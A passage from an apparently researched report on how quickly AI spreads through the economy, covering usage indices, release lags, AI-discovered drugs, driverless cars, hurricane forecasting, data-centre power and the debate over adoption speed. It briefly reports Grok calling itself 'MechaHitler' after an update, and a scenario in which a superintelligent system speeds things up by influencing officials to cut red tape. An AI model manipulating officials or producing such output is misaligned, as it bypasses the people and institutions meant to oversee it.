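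Israel led the September 2025 edition with a score of 7, and Australia scored 4.10. The scores are relative, so a country's score can fall while its use grows if use grows faster elsewhere. A country can also have high total use but a low rate of use. India accounted for 7.2% of all Claude use in that edition, second only to the United States, but scored 0.27.

The index covers only Anthropic's customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and a country where most people prefer ChatGPT will score low however much AI they use. But broader estimates show a similar divide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. It says that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

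Claude's users are unusual within each country too. Computing and mathematical work makes up about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs. In the second quarter of 2026, 72% of American managers said in the household survey that they used generative AI for work, according to FRED, but management makes up only 4% of Claude sessions. This is probably because Anthropic sorts conversations by task, so a manager who asks for help with a spreadsheet or an email counts under another occupation.

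Bick and colleagues found that software used to sort several companies' chat records puts too many conversations into general categories, because it has the text but usually not the user's job. It classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. The records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were also only weakly correlated on which tasks people use AI for, with correlations below 0.4.

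Surveys are therefore a better guide to differences between industries. Allen reports that 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services, such as law and accounting, used generative AI for work in November 2025. About 30% of firms in each of these industries reported using AI, compared with 18% of firms nationally. Haltiwanger names shops, restaurants, hotels, transport and farming among the industries below the average.

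### From finished model to public release

All these figures cover models that have been released to the public, but laboratories have each model for some time before releasing it. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after testing and adjusting the model.

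In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The public had to wait longer for some uses, because Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent certain requests to a weaker model.

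Gaps of a few months between developing a model and releasing it matter little beside the years firms take to adopt AI, but they may be growing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Outsiders cannot test these models, so they know about the size of the gap only from the companies and their employees.

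A laboratory can still use an unreleased model internally. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing, and better internal models could speed up AI research before any customer has access to them. A forecaster who counts from public release would miss that use, but would expect effects in the rest of the economy too soon if they counted from a laboratory's first report of a capability and assumed that customers get it immediately.

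## AI in medicine, vehicles, weather forecasting and power supply

Most office workers can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, so surveys of AI use mainly cover the settings where it spreads most easily. A new drug, a driverless car or a power station still needs trials, permits or construction, even when AI helps design it. So far AI has greatly sped up the steps that people do at a computer, but the other steps mostly take as long as they did before.

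### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The dates below come from the company's statements and papers, and from the plan reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

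| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI system identifies TNIK as a target | end of 2019 | |
| Company chooses a molecule to develop | about mid-2021 | about 18 months |
| First tests in humans | about the first half of 2022 | about a year |
| First Phase 2a patient | June 2023 | about a year |
| Last Phase 2a patient finishes | August 2024 | 14 months |
| First Phase 3 patient | 9 September 2026 | 25 months |
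| Last Phase 3 patient joins | November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| First Phase 3 results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) | 3 months |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) | 6 months |

According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval "under favorable conditions" three to four years after the start of Phase 3. That would be between September 2029 and September 2030, with the company's own plan at the later end of that range.

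AI clearly helped before the trials. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the target to a molecule worth developing took about 18 months. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives 30 months from the start of the project to human testing, a stage that often takes three to six years.

Only part of that saving came from AI. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that getting from discovery to a development candidate normally takes about four and a half years, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026). He estimated that working in China saves about two years and that adding AI brings the total down to 9 to 12 months. By these figures, AI accounts for a little under half of the saving, though Zhavoronkov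 has a commercial interest in the estimate because he sells the technology.

Insilico also benefited from the work of other researchers, who had studied TNIK for years as a target for cancer drugs and had published its structure. Insilico's software used that structure to design the molecule. The AI system made a new connection between TNIK and lung scarring, but the decades of basic research it needed had already been done.

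After the first human test, the timetable looks ordinary. Zhavoronkov told reporters that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If rentosertib's developer keeps to its plan, the drug will take a little over eight years from first human test to approval, almost exactly the median of 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found for drugs in general.

Most of the planned four years from the first Phase 3 patient to approval will go on finding 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and then waiting for the last of them to complete 52 weeks of treatment. The gap between the two trials is 25 months, which is longer than the combined gaps between trials for a typical drug in 2025, about 20 months. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial. Skipping that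 trial, which had nothing to do with AI, may have prevented an even longer wait.

The earlier results show why the company needs a long trial. In Phase 2a, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 millilitres. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the difference was 119 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 250, so the drug may work very well or hardly at all.

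### Trial results for other AI-found drugs

Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill tested in nearly 3,000 patients, is further along than rentosertib. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application to sell it and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. In one Phase 3 trial it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and companies have no agreed standard for the label, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. By the tracker's count, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval in mid-November 2026.

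The most often quoted success rates come from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results, 21 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. In 2023, 67 of the 75 were still in trials.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | 95% confidence interval | All drugs |
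|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 47–52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 28–39% |

The Phase 1 advantage is too large to attribute to chance, but the Phase 2 success rate of 40% is almost uninformative because it comes from only 10 trials. Commentators have interpreted it in opposite ways because they use different benchmarks. ProMarket treats 40% as the industry's ordinary rate and concludes that AI has made almost no difference in Phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares 40%, also from 10 trials, with an industry average of 29% and reports an improvement.

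More recent figures support this. Roland found that small companies' AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years. Their Phase 2 results were similar to those of comparable companies, and there were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. That cohort was also small, but IQVIA had checked that each project used AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a higher Phase 2 success rate, 45% against 29% for the industry, based on what it calls limited clinical data.

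A plausible explanation is that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule's safety, while Phase 2 tests the biology behind its target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet reduce uncertainty about the biology. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, offer an explanation less favorable to AI. They argue that most AI projects choose familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

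Improving only the Phase 1 success rate would still be valuable. If it rose to 75% and the success rates of later phases stayed the same, a new drug's chance of approval would go from 6.7% to about 11% on Norstella's figures, or from 11.9% to about 17% on IQVIA's. Patients would get more drugs from the same number of attempts, but each drug would take just as long to develop.

Several well-known candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* also describes a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy and an Exscientia programme that the company stopped after disappointing data from a competitor. Rentosertib and zasocitinib are the survivors of this group, so their timelines have the same bias as those of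 other approved or nearly approved drugs.

AI might shorten the time spent on trials by preventing those that are bound to fail. A start-up called BioinvestGPT simulates trials with virtual patients, and five of the six predictions it shared with Reuters in advance were correct, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the record is encouraging but limited evidence. Investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, but companies concentrated it on tasks such as designing molecules rather than on trials, which are the bottleneck.

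### Medical software

AI software for doctors reaches the market much faster than drugs do. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had about 1,250 entries by July 2025, most of them programs that help radiologists read scans. Manufacturers can usually avoid a new clinical trial because the law lets them show instead that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Medical AI devices authorized for sale in the United States have seen little use, at least according to insurance records. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) examined claims for AI services between 2018 and mid-2023. Only two uses, assessing blocked heart arteries and detecting eye damage from diabetes, had passed 10,000 claims. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have regular eye examinations,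 so 10,000 claims over several years is very few.

Insurance claims miss some use of medical AI because hospitals cannot bill separately for most AI tools. A scanner that sharpens its own images with AI, for example, does not appear in the claims as AI use. But billing also partly explains the slow adoption, since a hospital has to pay for a tool it cannot bill for with savings elsewhere. Each program also usually does one narrow task, such as detecting a brain bleed, and the hospital has to connect it to its own systems.

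Hospitals have been quicker to use AI that comes with software they already own. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Many got them from the supplier of their patient-records system. Use again spread faster than the evidence for it, since only 61% of the hospitals with such models had checked their accuracy on their own patients.

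### Driverless cars since 1987

At a talk in 1987, Brooks saw a self-driving vehicle on a motorway outside Munich. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the city's military university, had fitted a van with cameras and computers that could steer it along an empty road at motorway speed. In 1995 his team's car travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, driving itself for about 95% of the distance.

Eliminating the other 5% took another generation. In 2007 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race through a mock town, and six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Google began its own project in 2009, and Brooks rode in one of its cars on a Californian motorway in 2012. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after the Munich tests and 13 after the race.

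Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Brooks reports that the company now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, or roughly one for every 65,000 household vehicles in the United States. Driverless cars are therefore still far below a fifth of the fleet, decades after they were first demonstrated. A taxi carries more passengers than a private car, so their share of journeys is larger than their share of vehicles, but it is still tiny.

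For most of this time the cars simply weren't good enough. Once they were, the companies had to prove it, and fatal accidents are so rare that proof takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far cars must travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers:

miles = -ln(1 - confidence) / death rate

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and 4,000 cars would take less than four months. A company therefore needs a large fleet to gather the evidence quickly, but regulators and the public want to see it before they accept that many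 cars on the road.

Waymo has partly avoided this problem by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles. Similarly, the FDA accepts a shrinking tumour as evidence in place of longer survival, though serious crashes are more closely related to fatal ones than many surrogate endpoints are to the outcomes that matter to patients.

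One accident can also undo years of progress. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the taxi business a year later.

Even a rapid expansion of self-driving cars would be limited by how quickly physical goods can be put in place. Waymo has to buy cars, fit them with sensors, find depots and chargers, and prepare for each new city. People who already own cars would replace them only as they wore out, which is also how catalytic converters spread.

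### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have adopted AI much faster. Google DeepMind released GraphCast, one of the first AI models to rival the best conventional forecasts, in December 2022. Two and a half years later, in June 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models. It now ranks DeepMind's newer hurricane model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

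Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI model learns from past weather which conditions tend to follow which. GraphCast's developers trained it on 39 years of global records that European forecasters had already assembled, so they did not have to collect any data. If the work of assembling those records is counted, GraphCast's development began long before 2022, just as work on the COVID-19 vaccines began long before the vaccines themselves.

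Old records also let forecasters test a model before they rely on it. They can give it the conditions from a few days before a past storm, without the outcome, and compare its forecast with the storm's actual track. Drug companies cannot test a new molecule this way, because no past patients have taken it.

New evidence also arrives quickly, because a five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and a model that issues a forecast every six hours produces 28 during a week-long storm. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. Forecasters could see the model's output when they made the official forecasts, so they may have given it too little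 weight, but part of one season is a small sample.

Trying a new model involves little risk or extra work because human forecasters still issue the warnings. They have long compared several models that disagree, and they can ignore one that gives a strange answer. They receive the AI forecast over existing networks and use it in much the same way as the others. Once the center adopts a model, everyone who relies on its warnings benefits without having to decide anything, much as internet users got IPv6 from their providers.

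AI weather models still depend on parts of the older forecasting system. They need measurements of the current atmosphere from satellites, aircraft and weather stations, and conventional software usually combines those measurements into a starting point for the forecast. A model trained only on past weather could also make a poor forecast of a storm unlike any in its training records, which is a good reason to keep the physical models running.

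### Electricity for data centres

AI also depends on the energy sector, which has some of the longest lags between invention and widespread use. Bengio and colleagues name energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. The problem is mainly timing, because companies can build a data centre much faster than they can get power to it.

Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, inside a disused factory. In March 2025 it bought the building for a second, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that by September 2026 this second site had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Both projects were unusually fast, since a data centre normally takes two to three years to get running, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

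| Project | Typical or recorded time |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, from buying the building to 946 megawatts | 18 months |
| Ordinary data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| New gas turbine, judged by one maker's order book | about 4 years |
| Power plant, from requesting a US grid connection to operating | almost 5 years |
| New transmission line in an advanced economy | 4 to 8 years |
| Latest US nuclear reactors, construction only | 10 to 11 years |

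The grid figure is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's median for plants that began operating in 2023. The median was under two years in 2008. Much of the time is spent on studies of how each new plant would affect the network and on the upgrades identified in those studies. The range for transmission lines comes from the IEA. The reactors are the two at Vogtle in Georgia, where construction began in 2013 and commercial operation started in 2023 and 2024.

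The turbine figure is an estimate. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait around four years, or less if others cancelled or the company expanded further. Manufacturers have been wary of building factories that might sit idle if the boom ends, a concern Shell also described for solar panels.

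xAI kept to its schedule by going around the grid. It brought in mobile gas turbines to generate power beside the data centre, and local residents objected to the pollution. Other companies have ordered batteries, fuel cells and smaller engines, or agreed to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. These measures can save years, but they usually cost more, and they depend on equipment that also comes from factories with limited capacity.

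A power shortage limits how many users an AI company can serve and how much work each can give the software, but it does not stop people from using AI software they already have. It therefore affects how intensively people use AI more than how many adopt it. Better chips and more efficient models also let a company do more with the same electricity, while steel mills and aluminium smelters can rarely make such gains as quickly.

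### What the fast cases have in common

Sector alone is a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Drug design with AI spread quickly inside one of the slowest industries, because chemists can generate and reject molecules on a computer without harming anyone. One company that used it then waited 25 months between two trials. A forecaster would do better to list the steps between a working AI system and its benefit, and ask which of them AI can do.

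The cases differ most clearly in how long it takes to learn whether the system works. Hurricane forecasters find out in days and driverless-car companies after millions of miles, while Insilico expects to wait more than three years from its first Phase 3 patient to its first results. The other large difference is how much has to be built. DeepMind's forecasts needed no new satellites, but a driverless taxi needs a car and a data centre needs a power supply.

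Medical software complicates this explanation. The insurance records show little use of it, even though a radiologist can check an AI reading within minutes and overrule it, hospitals already have the scanners, and the FDA has cleared hundreds of products. The hurricane center gains directly from a better forecast, whereas a hospital may pay for a tool that mostly benefits patients or insurers. Fast feedback and existing equipment therefore seem to help only when the organisation adopting the technology has a reason to want it.

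## Arguments over whether past lags apply to AI

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years mostly accept that earlier technologies spread slowly. They argue that AI will spread faster because a system that could do most human work could also do the training, paperwork and reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electricity and computers. Critics reply that laws, habits and physical processes cause much of the delay, and would also delay a more capable system.

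### The case for decades

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

They divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and lists what slows it:

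| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | large language models | researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Faster AI research directly shortens only the first stage. An AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

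The same example shows how quickly such a barrier can disappear. GPT-5, released in August 2025, applied longer reasoning automatically to some queries, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn anything, just as most people who use IPv6 never chose to use it.

The stages also depend on one another, since developers often need experience from real use to improve a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts Waymo's two decades of development with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player within three hours by playing against itself. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but Waymo could add cars only as it showed that the existing ones were safe.

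Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption comes mostly from high-stakes decisions. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Buyers who have seen prediction tools fail have good reason to adopt them slowly. For example, one hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

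Brooks expects an even longer wait. He allows 20 years for software to reach large scale, and holds that reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use, as it did with home electrification, air travel and container shipping. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake.

Fifty years is too long to be a general minimum for the time between a technology's introduction and its large economic effects. American factories had their productivity surge about 40 years after Edison's first power station, and the computer boom of 1995 began 24 years after the microprocessor. Adoption lags between countries have also shortened.

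### The case for years

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that they looked at the wrong kind of AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its systems and train its staff. But a doctor who wants a second opinion can describe the case to a chatbot in ordinary language without the hospital knowing.

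The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys must have used different questions or sampled very different doctors, and neither shows how far AI has changed medical practice. In both cases the doctor still makes the decision, which is partly why this use can spread without anyone's approval.

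In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) goes further and compares advanced AI with new workers rather than new tools. He argues that companies hire people all the time without redesigning themselves, and that an AI worker should be easier to take on because a company can copy one that has already proved itself. He therefore thinks "diffusion" is an excuse. In his view, if firms aren't using AI for most of their work, it is because the models still can't do it.

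AI is also improving much faster as it spreads than electric motors did. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). A firm that tried an agent in the autumn of 2025 and gave up could have got a very different result from the same supplier that winter. But rapid improvement can slow adoption, because a hospital or bank that has to test each new version may never finish testing one before the next arrives.

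Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he argued that selling AI to companies still takes a lot of work, even when the product is good.

Amodei profits if people expect rapid change, so his spending is better evidence of what he believes than his statements are. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than its largest rivals because, he said, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He would have much less reason for caution if he were sure that customers would start using each new capability immediately.

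### Whether AI can do the reorganising

Software development is the best test of these claims, because AI is very good at it and it is lightly regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call adoption there "exceptionally rapid". They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which found that AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

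Their explanation is that programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build, checking it and taking responsibility for it. A standard formula shows how such steps limit the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 - c + c/s)

If AI makes coding 8 times faster and developers' work as a whole 1.3 times faster, coding must have taken up about 26% of their working time. That is plausible, because earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.36.

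The calculation is rough, since an agent may write eight lines where a person would have written three. But it implies that the overall speed-up would rise to 2.2 if AI also made half of the remaining work eight times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better models will bring this about. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so just as cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions that still set products apart. Their argument about checking is weaker because it relies partly on AI's current unreliability. In one set of logged sessions, developers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced, and that share could rise considerably as agents improve.

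New companies can avoid reorganisation because they have no old procedures to replace. A start-up can use AI for most of its work from the beginning, much as a manufacturer in the 1920s could build a new factory around electric motors. Investors are also buying accounting firms and dental practices to rebuild them around AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to tell whether this will work.

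Even a company much better than its competitors takes time to affect the whole economy. One that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes nine years to pass half. If its share grew tenfold each year, it would take less than three. A software company could conceivably grow that fast, but not one that needs dentists, clinics and licences.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) dispute the broader assumption that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions. An AI-run firm would still need courts to enforce its contracts, banks to hold its money and customers who trust it.

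### Competition between adopters

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. This is true where they can take customers from slower competitors. A software company that releases better products in half the time will force its rivals to respond, but a patient in an ambulance doesn't choose a hospital by its computer systems. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though the delay is clearly harmful, because no competitor can take over its airspace.

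Competition can also spread AI without much benefit. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer arguments, each side has to keep up with the other, but their clients gain little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such contests in law and scientific research.

Pressure to adopt AI can lead companies to act before they have put it to use. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made such cuts because of AI already in use.

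The scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on fast adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, not by every hospital and law firm. Fast adoption is most plausible at the AI companies, because they understand the technology, face little regulation and already use their own models for research. If that research produced vastly more capable systems, ordinary firms' slow adoption of today's AI would be a poor guide to how quickly they would adopt the new systems.

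Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to help with these obstacles too, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

### Regulators and liability

Rules restrict some uses of AI more than others. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to using it. The AI Futures Project cites this episode as evidence that fear of errors won't hold AI back, but it shows only that consumers will accept an unreliable free product. A hospital that used a diagnostic system with the same record would risk being sued and losing its licence.

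Doctors can also lose malpractice cases, and regulators decide which medical devices they may use. A capable AI system could prepare an application for approval much faster than people can, but that would save little time at the FDA, where the review takes less than a tenth as long as a drug's trials.

Governments can relax or tighten the rules for reasons that do not depend closely on how capable the AI is. They relaxed them quickly for COVID-19 vaccines, and might do so again if AI produced obviously valuable treatments or if they feared falling behind another country. They might equally tighten them after a serious accident, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

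Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to keep people accountable even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone, and they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. That weakens it as a forecast, because societies may not keep a person in charge of each important decision even if they should, especially if doing so becomes expensive.

Radiology shows how long people can remain in a job even when machines do well at it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Official forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill.

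### Trials and construction

Some steps take a minimum amount of time however capable the AI is, but that minimum is usually much shorter than past lags. The treatment periods in the Phase 2a and Phase 3 trials of the drug rentosertib add up to about 15 months, out of more than eight years from the first human test to planned approval. AI could speed up some of the remaining work, but a rare disease has few patients, and they still have to agree to take part.

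Delays would also continue after approval. Founderboat (2026) quotes Amodei's example of the polio vaccine, which has existed for decades while health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease. The remaining obstacles include war and mistrust, which a better vaccine would not remove.

The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently would not need decades on the road. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must always learn slowly, but the system would still have to be proven safe, and Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles apply however quickly the software learned. Licensing officials do not require such proof from a teenager, whose bad habits affect one car, whereas a fault in a driverless system can affect thousands of cars.

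Estimates of construction speed depend heavily on assumptions about robots. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. Binder found that the system's capacity could double within weeks. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, whereas the world's solar output grew by 30% in 2025.

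Binder's estimate begins after the robots exist, but people would first have to build the factories that make them, using today's suppliers, permits and power lines. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry presents more barriers than office work, particularly where firms must build robots or refit factories, but it doesn't consider these barriers insurmountable.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought much harder about how capable AI might become than about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes that forecasters choose one technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long the technology would take. This would be more informative than applying a single lag to every technology.

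### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates a new one. AI resembles several sets, and the expected wait depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks:

| Reference class | Wait it suggests | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 40 years from the first power station to the surge in factory productivity | firms that rebuild their work around AI pull far ahead of those that only add it |
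| Software | about 20 years to reach large scale, by Brooks's estimate | uptake depends more on training and switching costs than on how capable the models are |
| New workers | weeks or months for each job | firms hand over whole jobs soon after a model can do them |
| Earlier AI | from 2.5 years for hurricane forecasts to 33 for driverless taxis | uptake is fastest where users can quickly check that the AI works |

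None of the comparisons with electricity, older business software, new workers or earlier AI systems fits current AI well. Electricity needed wiring and new buildings, while a chatbot runs on equipment most offices already have. Older business software couldn't read a company's documents and adjust to its procedures. An AI system can't be held responsible for a mistake as a new worker can, so some person or company has to answer for it. Earlier AI systems usually did one task each.

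The new-worker comparison implies that AI could spread quickly through normal staff turnover. American employers hire about 5 million people in a typical month, mostly to replace others who have left. If AI could do whole jobs, firms could adopt it by not refilling those posts, and much of the workforce would change within a few years. But the comparison assumes that AI can do whole jobs, which is the point in dispute.

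Epoch AI calls trading historical analogies "reference class tennis". The economist Paul Krugman thinks commentators rely too much on electrification. He would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and to the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early. His examples matter because reference classes are also used to estimate how large an effect will be and how long it will last, and a short lag could lead to a small boom.

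*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap mostly shows how much people's answers depend on the wording, because the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The paper nevertheless describes the later date as including economic deployment, which would make the gap a measure of the lag between invention and widespread use.

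A sudden improvement in AI is a better test. If Patel is right, use and output should both jump soon after models become able to do a job, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, use may rise quickly but output should rise slowly. Coding agents have so far spread quickly but raised releases only modestly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. If the new-worker comparison is correct, the gap between eight times as much code and 30% more releases should narrow over the next few years.

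Patel's view is hard to refute with slow uptake alone, because he can always say that the models still lack something. Researchers need to measure what AI can do in real jobs separately from how many firms use it. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for this purpose. If tests showed that AI could do a job reliably, but hardly any firm used it for years afterwards, that would be strong evidence for a long lag.

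### Common ground and changes of mind

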